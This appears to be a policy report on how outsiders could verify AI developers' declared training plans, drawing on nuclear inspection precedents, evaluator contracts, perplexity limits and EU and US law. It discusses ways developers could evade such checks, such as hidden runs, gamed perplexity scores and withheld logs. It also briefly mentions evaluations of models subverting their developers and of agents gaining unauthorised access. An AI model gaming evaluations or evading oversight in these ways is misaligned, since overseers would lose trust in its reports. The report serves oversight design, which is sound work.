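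A longer wait makes the start date less important. In the earlier example, the parties could disagree by eight days about when training ended, depending on whether safety corrections counted as training. Eight days is more than half of a 14-day wait but only 9% of a 90-day one. The law could also create a dated record, because Amodei wants companies to complete a risk assessment whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally.

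In other ways the longer wait would be harder to check. Postponing every doubtful job for three months would be expensive, so teams would argue for more exemptions and evaluators would have to rule on them. The developer would also have more to gain by cheating. If it released the model to customers before the wait was over, its researchers could use the model through an ordinary customer account or a contractor. The wording Lifland quotes isn't limited to the model's own developer, so it would arguably also bar rivals from using the model to improve theirs. To check that, somebody would have to examine customers' requests.

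Logs might not last long enough either. Anthropic keeps customers' requests to its Mythos-class models, and the models' answers, for at least 30 days and then deletes them automatically, unless a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. If the company treated its own staff's logs the same way, an evaluator who arrived on day 31 could still check all of a 14-day wait, although the earliest records would be about to be deleted. An evaluator who arrived at the end of a 90-day wait might find the first 60 days of logs already deleted. The law would therefore have to require the company to keep the logs until someone had checked them.

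## Joint technical bodies

Even if all the logs survive, evaluators at two rival companies may interpret them differently. Suppose both companies promised not to start a new pretraining run before 10 January. One evaluator thinks a run starts with the first job that trains the new model on more than 500 chips, while the other thinks it starts when engineers launch the final configuration. Both could report that the promise was kept, even if one company started two weeks before the other.

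A joint technical body would settle such differences in advance. It is a standing group of experts from several parties (companies, governments or both) that receives declared plans, agrees how to measure them and examines anomalies. Nobody has set one up for AI developers' plans, so most of the evidence about how one might work comes from nuclear and military agreements.

### What separate audits miss

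The body's members would need to agree on measurements as well as definitions. In the earlier compute ledger, assuming 50% utilisation instead of 40% left enough chip time for a second run. Two evaluators who assumed different figures could therefore disagree about whether the same fleet had room for one.

Members would also submit their plans on the same form and the same day, perhaps every month, so that no company could adjust its dates after seeing a rival's. The body could then add the declarations together, which no single auditor can do. For example, a cloud provider might lease 60,000 chips at one site to developers A and B. If A declares 25,000 and B declares 15,000, each company's evaluator may find every declared chip and have no reason to look for the other 20,000.

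A record of past disputes would help the body judge new ones. One batch of chips missing from a list is probably a mistake, but a third omission within a year should be investigated more closely. Without a record, new staff wouldn't know about the first two.

### One anomaly, from question to finding

The body could deal with those 20,000 missing chips as follows:

1. **Notification.** On 1 December, the provider's figures reach the body. Its staff ask A and B to list their chips at the site again, without telling either what the other declared. They also ask both companies and the provider to stop deleting logs.
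2. **Explanation.** By 3 December, A has shown that its list matches its contract. B replies that another 20,000 chips have arrived but are still going through acceptance tests, so it hasn't listed them yet.
3. **Comparison.** The provider's bills show that B has paid full rent on those chips since 20 November. Rent often starts only after the tests, so the body asks to see the chips.
4. **Inspection.** Two inspectors visit on 5 December. The power meter shows the chips running near full power for the eleven days before the question arrived, which is 5.28 million chip-hours, or 18% of the 28.8-million-hour example run. The scheduler log lists one job, named "acceptance test", that saved checkpoints.
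5. **Finding.** The inspectors compare the job's configuration and data with those approved for B's next model, and the body reports by 11 December.

If the job ran a standard test program, B's declaration was incomplete but B kept its promise about the start date. If the job was training the next model, B also broke that promise. B can attach its objections in either case. The inspectors should also hash the saved checkpoints so that they can check in January whether the declared run starts from one of them.

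### Ten-year nuclear plans

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, already receives declarations of future plans. Under Article 2 of its Model Additional Protocol (1997), a state gives the agency its general plans for developing its nuclear fuel cycle, including research, over the next ten years and updates them by 15 May each year.

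Inspectors can't visit a plant that hasn't been built, so they compare the plans for it with trade data, research papers and what they see at existing sites. Under Article 4, they can ask for access to settle a question about whether a declaration is correct and complete, usually with 24 hours' notice. They must normally give the state a chance to explain first, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. The walk-through above follows the same order.

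The protocol has two weaknesses as a model. First, a state only has to declare plans "when approved by the appropriate authorities", so it can delay declaring them by postponing formal approval. An AI company could similarly book chips before its board approves a training run, so bookings should trigger a declaration too. Second, states choose whether to accept the protocol. Iran signed it in December 2003, applied it without ratifying it, and stopped applying it in February 2006.

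### Early notice of new nuclear plants

A rule called Code 3.1 governs when a state must tell the IAEA about a new nuclear facility. The original version, from the 1970s, normally required a state to provide the design at least 180 days before nuclear material first arrived. A state could therefore spend years building an enrichment plant in secret without breaking the rule. The IAEA's board changed the rule in 1992, and states that accept the modified version must send preliminary design information as soon as they decide to build.

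Iran accepted the modified rule in February 2003, after an opposition group revealed its enrichment site at Natanz. In March 2007 Iran announced that it was going back to the old rule. The IAEA replied that Iran couldn't change the arrangement by itself. In September 2009 Iran told the agency about a second enrichment plant, Fordow, which it was building inside a mountain. Days later the American, French and British leaders announced that their intelligence services had been watching the site.

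Iran said it made the decision to build Fordow in the second half of 2007, when, by its own account, the old rule applied. The IAEA had satellite images of construction at the site from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006. If Iran made the decision before March 2007, it broke the newer rule, which even Iran accepted was in force until then. The images showed digging but could not establish when Iran made the decision.

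Under the modified rule, an AI developer would give notice when its managers approve a training run instead of when the run starts. A joint body would then have had Anthropic's original November date on file before the company postponed it. But Fordow shows that a developer could dispute when it made the decision, so the body would need dated approval memos.

### Iran's enrichment plan and the Joint Commission

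The 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six world powers came closest to checking conduct against a declared plan. Iran promised to follow its own long-term plan for enrichment and enrichment research that it would submit with its Additional Protocol declaration. The IAEA was to confirm every year that the nature, scope and scale of Iran's enrichment matched the plan (Annex I, paragraph 52). The agreement also set public limits, such as at most 5,060 working centrifuges for ten years and enrichment to no more than 3.67% for fifteen.

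The powers, Iran and the European Union sat on a Joint Commission that handled disputes. If Iran and the IAEA could not settle a request to visit a suspicious site within 14 days, the commission had seven days to advise on a solution, by consensus or by five votes out of eight. Iran then had three days to carry it out. The four Western governments and the EU together held five votes, so Iran, Russia and China could not block a decision.

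That makes 24 days in all, which is too long when checking a training run. In that time, a hidden run on 20,000 chips would use another 11.52 million chip-hours, or 40% of the example run's total. The evidence may also disappear sooner than in nuclear inspections, since a company may delete its logs after a month, whereas traces of uranium can stay in a building for years.

The Joint Commission of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal could deal with small problems. In 2016 Iran's stock of heavy water, which some reactors use, twice rose slightly above the agreed 130 tonnes, and Iran shipped the surplus abroad. The commission also agreed in private on technical interpretations of the deal's limits. Critics accused it of granting secret exemptions, and the IAEA published the documents that December. A body that checks AI developers' plans should publish how it interprets its rules, even if the plans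 are confidential.

The United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in July 2019 and ended the additional inspections in February 2021. Inspection failures did not cause the breakdown. A joint body can give its members good evidence that the others are keeping their promises, but it can't prevent a member from leaving.

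### Military plans and budgets

Under the Vienna Document (2011), the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe exchange defence plans every year. Each state describes how it intends to change the size, structure, training and equipment of its forces, and sends its military budget within three months of approving it. Other states then have two months to ask questions, which the state must try to answer fully and promptly. The document describes these exchanges as "informational only". Its inspections check troops, equipment and exercises, not whether a government is following its plan.

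States also give at least 42 days' notice of exercises with 9,000 troops or more, and must invite observers if 13,000 take part. Russia declared 12,700 for its Zapad exercise in 2017, while several Western governments thought the true number was far higher. The rules also exempt exercises that a state orders without warning its own troops. A compute threshold for AI runs would similarly encourage developers to declare figures just below it, and an exemption for urgent experiments would encourage them to classify runs as urgent.

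On 11 February 2022, Ukraine used another part of the document to demand an explanation for the Russian forces near its border. Russia did not answer within the required 48 hours. It also did not attend the meeting Ukraine then requested, and it invaded on 24 February. The procedure put Russia's refusal on record within days, which was useful to other governments but did not protect Ukraine.

### Twenty-four IAEA tools

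The nuclear system has many tools besides declarations of plans. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looks for an equivalent of each for model development and for compute. It assesses how hard each would be to build, whether countries would have to cooperate, who would want it and how soon it could start. The main text works through three of them.

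| IAEA tool | Version for AI | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of news, research papers, images and other open sources | A public database on models, companies and hardware | High, because nobody needs permission to build it |
| Voluntary reports beyond what the law requires | Extra disclosures, such as compute summaries and test results | Medium, because companies have to agree |
| Itemised list of nuclear material at a site | Confidential list of all hardware in a data centre | Low, because an authority would have to demand it |

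These ratings measure how easy each tool would be to introduce, not how much it would reveal. An open-source database would rarely contain a secret start date, but it could preserve public promises, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus announcement, after a company removes them from its website. The hardware list would be much more useful for finding the 20,000 missing chips, but it is the hardest of the three to get.

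Voluntary reports could also arrive more often than formal ones. Krawec explains that states make formal reports under the Additional Protocol once a year but can send voluntary ones every month. She also recommends following the IAEA's example by comparing open sources, developers' disclosures and outsiders' own measurements.

### The US–China channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The difference may be harmless, since the White House uses "SI" as its name for AI in general, but neither quoted passage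 defines an incident.

Analysts already differ over which incidents should count. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The July attack on Hugging Face would clearly meet Triolo's test but might not meet Chan's.

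Triolo adds that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and would probably assign technical staff. He also thinks whether the channel survives tense periods would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

The channel was not designed to cover plans. An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong, and a training run can start ahead of schedule without any incident. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That could help them agree on measurements, but neither government would learn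 from it what the other's companies intend to do.

President Trump seemed to go further after meeting President Xi in Shenzhen that month, announcing on 20 November that they would establish "joint guardrails". Before the September summit he had written that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody has explained what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

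Bessent also said that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the written statements from the meeting do not mention this. Iran and the IAEA argued for years over which version of a written rule applied, and an unwritten promise would be even easier to dispute.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up (quoted by VOA). If he is right, the US and Chinese governments are unlikely to exchange training plans soon. They could still agree on what counts as a training run and who would answer questions about one, without revealing any company's dates.

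### National institutes and company forums

Some countries already have technical staff who could do this work. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union founded a network of government AI safety institutes, which has since run joint exercises to compare how its members test the same models. The exercises show that institutes can agree on measurements, but they involve models that already exist. China was not a founding member. Krawec suggests a separate international initiative on verification research, possibly under the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, that pays particular attention to joint work by the US and China.

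The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta later joined. Its members have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but not about when they will train their next models. The forum could draft common definitions quickly because its members employ the engineers who run the training jobs. But the members also fund it, so it would be a poor judge of whether one of them had broken a promise.

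### Data centres that both sides trust

Governments or companies that distrust each other could check records in a neutral data centre that they guard together, as Harack (2026) describes in *AI Verification*. The developer's chips would produce cryptographic commitments to their work as it happened. The developer would later bring the underlying files to the centre, where a program would test whether they matched the commitments and whether the work had followed the rules, and the checker would see only the result.

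To check a start date, both sides would first read the test program line by line. The developer would then bring in the run configuration, the initial weights and the log. The program would check that the files were unaltered, that the run began from fresh weights and that no listed job trained the model before the promised date. It would print "yes" or "no" and erase everything else.

Developers can prepare for a test if they know exactly what it contains, so the centre has to hide the test from them as well as hide their files from the checker. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have shown that this two-way privacy works on a small scale with existing secure chips. Harack thinks this hardware is probably good enough for commercial models but not for secrets that a major power would try hard to steal. He expects a more complete system to take a few years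 of research, engineering and policymaking.

Such a centre might also be slow. Rerunning 150 ten-minute segments of the example run takes 500,000 chip-hours, so a centre with 1,000 chips would need about three weeks, if it could split the work among so few chips. Its reruns, like any reruns of declared work, would also miss a hidden run on chips that produced no commitments.

Amodo lists three claims that a US-China scheme might check: that certain chips only run finished models, that a company is running a specific model that passed agreed tests, and that training follows agreed code and data. Checking the third claim comes closest to checking a plan, because both sides could settle the code and data before the run begins.

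### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

A joint body that wanted to limit the pace of AI development would also need a way to measure it. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. For each token in a passage, the model gives the token that actually comes next some probability p. Over N tokens,

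log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p

A lower score means better predictions. Pachocki published scores for OpenAI's models from before the later stages of training. The last column below converts each score into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
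|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began producing major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to pass a certain perplexity score until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which looks for signs of trouble in a model's written reasoning. He admitted that he didn't know what capabilities would appear in the next range of scores. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that Reuters found the proposal did not specify the milestone, how to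 measure it or who would verify it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* adds that Pachocki set no first limit or date.

Perplexity has an advantage over compute for checking plans. A compute ceiling misses gains from better algorithms, while perplexity would reflect at least those from pretraining. Perplexity also falls gradually during a training run, so an evaluator with access to the checkpoints could see a model approaching a limit before the model reached it.

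### What could distort the score

**Different tokens.** Developers divide text into tokens in different ways. If one model splits 1,000 bytes of text into 250 tokens and scores 0.80, its total loss is 200. Another that splits the same text into 200 tokens and scores 1.00 has the same total loss, so it predicts the text equally well. Yet the gap between 0.80 and 1.00 is as large as nearly all the progress from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's first models below 0.8. Dividing the loss by bytes instead of tokens removes the problem:

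bits per byte = total loss ÷ (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Both models then score 0.29. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested this measure when he published the MAI-2 score. Microsoft's score was directly comparable only because the company used OpenAI's tokens and had access to OpenAI's test text, which Suleyman called a special case.

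A model's score depends on the text used to test it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. A model trained on less code would score worse but would not necessarily be weaker at biology or persuasion. If some of the test text leaked into training, the score would look too good. For example, if 5% leaked and the model's loss on that part fell from 0.80 to 0.10, the average would drop to 0.765, close to the score at which OpenAI's model began producing major mathematics.

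Later training that teaches a model to reason step by step can greatly improve it without lowering its perplexity, as Pachocki acknowledged. thezvi points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A perplexity limit would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in those years.

Some text is impossible to predict, so no model can reach a score of zero, and nobody knows what the lowest possible score is. If it were 0.60, going from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable error, and going from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half of what was left. Small changes near the lowest possible score could therefore matter more than large ones did earlier.

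Developers usually want a low score on the test, but a company close to the limit would want a high one so that it could continue. It might submit an older checkpoint, or leave code out of the training data until after the measurement. A joint body could make this harder by recording a hash of the model before choosing several kinds of recently written text to test it on. It would also need the job logs to check that the company had submitted its latest model.

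### Competition law

Competition law limits how much companies can do together without government involvement. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts normally treat a plain agreement among competitors to limit output as illegal whatever its benefits. The law is less strict about exchanging information, but future plans are among the riskiest things for rivals to share because knowing them makes coordination easier. European law also treats exchanges of future prices or quantities as especially suspect.

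No court has decided whether an agreement to delay training would count as limiting output. Developers could argue that they were setting a safety standard rather than dividing a market. But in 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from a professional society of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding because, it said, low bids endangered the public. The Court held that the society could not justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

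The concern about competition is reasonable. If the largest developers agreed to delay their next models, each could keep selling its current one without worrying that the others would release something better. They might also write rules that smaller companies could not afford to follow.

A joint body can reduce the risk from sharing information. Companies would send their plans to staff who work for none of them and who would publish only whether each company had kept its promise. In the walk-through above, neither A nor B learned how many chips the other had declared. But confidentiality would not make an illegal agreement legal. If companies promised one another to wait until March, making that promise could itself be illegal.

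Governments can remove much of the antitrust risk of an agreement between companies to limit AI development by setting the limit themselves or authorising the agreement. Section 708 of the US Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies to meet national defence needs, and gives participants a legal defence against antitrust claims for actions within the agreement. The attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission monitor these agreements. In 2020, the government used this power to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Before using it for AI, officials would have to decide whether pacing AI development qualified as a defence need.

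More than 1,200 employees of AI companies have asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Amodei and Pachocki among them. The signatories argue that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone. One signatory, John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, does not want the government to lead and would prefer companies to design voluntary mechanisms first. Another, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, hopes any new controls will not become excessive.

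Companies could follow Schulman's order for definitions and test methods, which need not reveal anyone's plans. A shared delay is different because it carries the greatest legal risk and would achieve little if a major developer stayed out. Section 708 protects companies that join an agreement, but it does not require any company to join or to tell a joint body when its next training run will start.

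## What private companies can withhold and what law can compel

Unless the law requires a developer to disclose its next start date, outsiders can learn it only on terms the developer accepts. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to such terms with outside evaluators, and the details of those terms determine whether the public would hear about a broken promise.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic is sorting its evaluators into three tiers, which Reuters described in October 2026.

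| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | Needs no approval, but Anthropic can require redactions | None named so far |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Much as in the second tier | METR |

A first-tier evaluator could find that pretraining began in December but never get permission to publish the finding. Without a report, readers couldn't tell whether the evaluator lacked permission or was still working. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

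METR has much stronger rights. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly dispute those redactions without revealing the withheld text.

The damage from a redaction depends on what it removes. Suppose METR writes that Anthropic kept its January promise, that the first large job started on 12 January, and that the job used 24,000 chips. Anthropic could remove the chip count, and even the date, and the public would still know that it had kept its promise. If it removed the first statement, readers would learn only that METR objected to the redaction.

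METR has some experience judging redactions. Anthropic gave it the redacted and unredacted drafts of a 2025 risk report, and METR commented on the redactions in its review. For a later review, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its February 2026 report.

### What a hidden architecture conceals

Press accounts differ on how Anthropic treats model architecture. Reuters lists it as off limits to METR, while an earlier version of the story, published by CNA as *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, lists "certain model architecture details" among the permitted redactions. An evaluator who can read the architecture but not publish it can still reach a conclusion, whereas one who can't read it has to trust some of the developer's numbers.

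Suppose a plan sets a ceiling of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. By the rule of thumb used earlier, training takes about six operations per weight for each token. A model with 500 billion weights trained on 13.3 trillion tokens uses about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is under the ceiling. A model with a trillion weights trained on the same number of tokens uses about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which exceeds it. An evaluator who knows only the number of tokens can't tell whether the developer stayed under the ceiling. They could calculate the total from chip-hours instead, but would have to estimate utilisation.

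Architecture also helps to show whether a job in December and a job in January trained the same model. Anthropic could hide the lines that specify the architecture and give the evaluator a salted hash of them for each job, using the same salt. Matching hashes would show that the architecture was identical, but different hashes would prove little, because engineers could have changed just one minor setting.

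Anthropic might instead let METR read compute figures but not publish them in the report. The public could then learn that a run stayed under its ceiling without learning the total. But nobody outside the two organisations could question METR's assumption about utilisation, or notice that the total left out a site they knew about from satellite images.

### The dispute over publication

Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators editorial freedom in September. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the subsequent negotiations who said that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

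Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

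Reuters relied on anonymous sources for its account of the negotiations, but it saw a contract of a kind that AI companies already use with evaluators. Under its terms, a company can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. A start date is confidential until the company announces it, so a clause like this could let a company stop an evaluator from publishing findings about the company's plans.

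On 14 October METR proposed its own terms. It wanted developers to allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Timely publication matters especially for plans, because if a company promises not to start a training run before 10 January and the evaluator can't report an earlier start until April, the run may be over by then. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter in September that also called for protection from retaliation.

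### OpenAI's narrower access

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire studies what happens inside models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for Apollo's team of six, who will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

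Under a separate rule, Apollo can publish what OpenAI staff tell its evaluators only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer casually mentions that a run began on 20 December, three weeks before the promised date. Apollo could publish that if it found the job in the scheduler log. Otherwise, it would need OpenAI to confirm an embarrassing fact. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could disclose this and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

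Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, reports that when employees outside an approved list contact the assessor Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Such an employee could not tell Apollo that work had started earlier than declared without the company's knowledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

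The agreements also limit what each group studies. Apollo will assess four claims about whether models try to subvert their developers, and METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. METR will see checkpoints from that run, which could help date it, but the announced work does not include checking when the next run starts. Mowshowitz contrasts these terms with the employee-like access that Altman promised in September.

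### Choosing, paying and dismissing evaluators

Both companies choose their evaluators, which would be a problem even if the evaluators were unpaid. METR's independence from company money is unusually clear. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. According to its *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could survive losing a client.

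Outside evaluators still need access from developers. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood Research came close to confirming this after investigating the Hugging Face attack. They stood by their findings and said that, beyond OpenAI's redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

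Goodfire's position is more awkward because OpenAI described its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's work. Mowshowitz also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator that might later sell itself to the company it evaluates has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

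A developer can also exclude an evaluator by refusing it access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although it had worked with the institute before. The institute depends on voluntary cooperation, so it could not compel Anthropic to provide access.

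A contract for checking a plan could at least guarantee the evaluator access until 30 days after the promised date, and require the company to announce any earlier end to that access. The company could still remove the evaluator early, but the public would know.

### The case for secrecy

Developers have good reason to limit what evaluators publish, since an evaluator who also works for a rival could pass on a training schedule from memory. Reuters reported that the companies had discussed two safeguards: having their own employees observe the evaluators, and barring evaluators from working at more than one company at a time.

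Plans would be harder to check if each developer needed its own team of evaluators or if an observer watched the evaluators work. If four developers each needed a separate team of six, the field would need 24 people instead of six who moved between them. An observer would see which logs an evaluator opened, and a company that knows which week an evaluator is studying can prepare an explanation for that week. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators, like the companies they examine, need privacy, and that current methods protect evaluators' privacy particularly badly.

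Thieves also target evaluators. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. METR (2026) describes precautions including security tests at least once a year and escalation of alerts unresolved after 12 hours. But six developers' training schedules held by one nonprofit would attract thieves more than any single company's would.

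These concerns justify keeping detailed records on the company's premises and delaying the publication of dates. They are a much weaker reason for withholding the conclusion, because a rival learns very little from confirmation that a company kept a promise it had already made in public.

### How far the bank-examiner comparison goes

Anthropic repeated Amodei's comparison with bank supervision when it announced METR's access, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR's daily work may be similar to that of bank supervisors, but its legal position is very different.

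| | METR at Anthropic | A federal examiner at a US national bank |
|---|---|---|
| Who lets them in | Anthropic | The bank has to, by law |
| What they can demand | Whatever the agreement covers | Any of the bank's records, and testimony under oath |
| Who pays | METR's donors | Banks, through compulsory fees |
| What deceiving them risks | Embarrassment, if it comes out | Up to 30 years in prison for a false entry in the books |
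| What they can do about a problem | Publish a finding | Refer it to a regulator that can order the bank to stop |
| What the public learns | The report, with any redactions | Usually nothing |

Banks pay for their own supervision, but they cannot choose a friendlier examiner or stop paying a strict one. This suggests that who controls the money matters more than who provides it. AI developers could similarly pay a compulsory fee to a public body that assigns the evaluators.

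METR publishes more of its findings than US bank regulators, who keep their examination findings confidential, partly because bad news about a bank can start a run on it. A law that copied bank supervision exactly could therefore produce excellent checks of AI companies' plans whose results the public never saw.

Regulators may also fail to use the legal powers they have. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open findings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not fully recognized the bank's weaknesses and had not acted forcefully enough on the ones they found.

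### Advance notice under European law

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to legally requiring developers to disclose a training plan. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission says it expects providers to estimate a model's total training compute before a large pretraining run begins, since they already have to plan their compute in advance.

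The example run of 20,000 chips for 60 days would cross the threshold after about 14.5 days, but the developer knows this as soon as managers approve the run. If they approve it on 1 February for a start on 1 March, the notice is due by 15 February, two weeks before training begins.

The notice has to contain evidence that the model meets the threshold, but not necessarily a start date. The notice would show that the developer was considering a large run by mid-February. A developer could also argue that it didn't know the run would go ahead until the first day of training, much as Iran disputed when it had decided to build Fordow.

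The guidelines accept estimates with an error of up to about 30%. For the example run, a 30% error is 8.64 million chip-hours, or eighteen more days on all 20,000 chips. That margin is good enough to decide whether a model is above a threshold, but it is far looser than the 5% tolerance in the example plan.

The Commission has had enforcement powers over these models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information from a provider. If those are insufficient, or if it is investigating systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model, including its source code, through the provider's interface or other technical means. Neither article gives it the right to search offices or data centres, so it would have to request job logs as documents and judge whether they are accurate.

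The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. It can also fine a provider for refusing access to a model. But the duties fall on companies that put models on the European market, and it is unclear how far they apply to a model that a developer trains only for its own staff.

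A voluntary code of practice helps companies comply with the Act. Companies that sign it agree to estimate when they will develop a model in a higher risk tier than any they already have. The estimate can be a range of dates, so it would rarely show whether a training run started early. The code also calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access, but it doesn't define "appropriate", as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out.

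### The American reports that never became routine

The United States briefly required AI developers to report planned training. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies that were developing the most powerful models or intended to. They had to report ongoing and planned training, how they secured it, who held the model weights, and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and total computing power.

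The order set an initial threshold of 10²⁶ operations for most models, ten times the European one. The example run, at about 4 × 10²⁵, would have fallen below it. The run on 100,000 chips for 60 days would have been just over twice the threshold.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring the reports every quarter. Companies would have had to report any covered activity under way or planned for the next six months, then answer the bureau's questions within 30 days. A company planning a training run for November 2026 would have had to report it by that summer. If the company then delayed the run to January, its next quarterly report would have shown the change, and the government would already have had the original plan on file.

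METR (2024) suggested that the bureau publish an encryption key, because companies would email these answers. It also suggested that the bureau state how it could share the information inside and outside government. Both suggestions address the same concern about trade secrets that later delayed the evaluators' contracts.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which allowed the government to require reports and inspect records and premises. Wilful refusal was a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. A false report could have led to up to five years in prison under the general law against lying to federal agencies. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had completed the rule. Two months later, METR advised the new administration to prepare for possible measures, including compulsory reporting of training runs.

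### California, New York and Illinois

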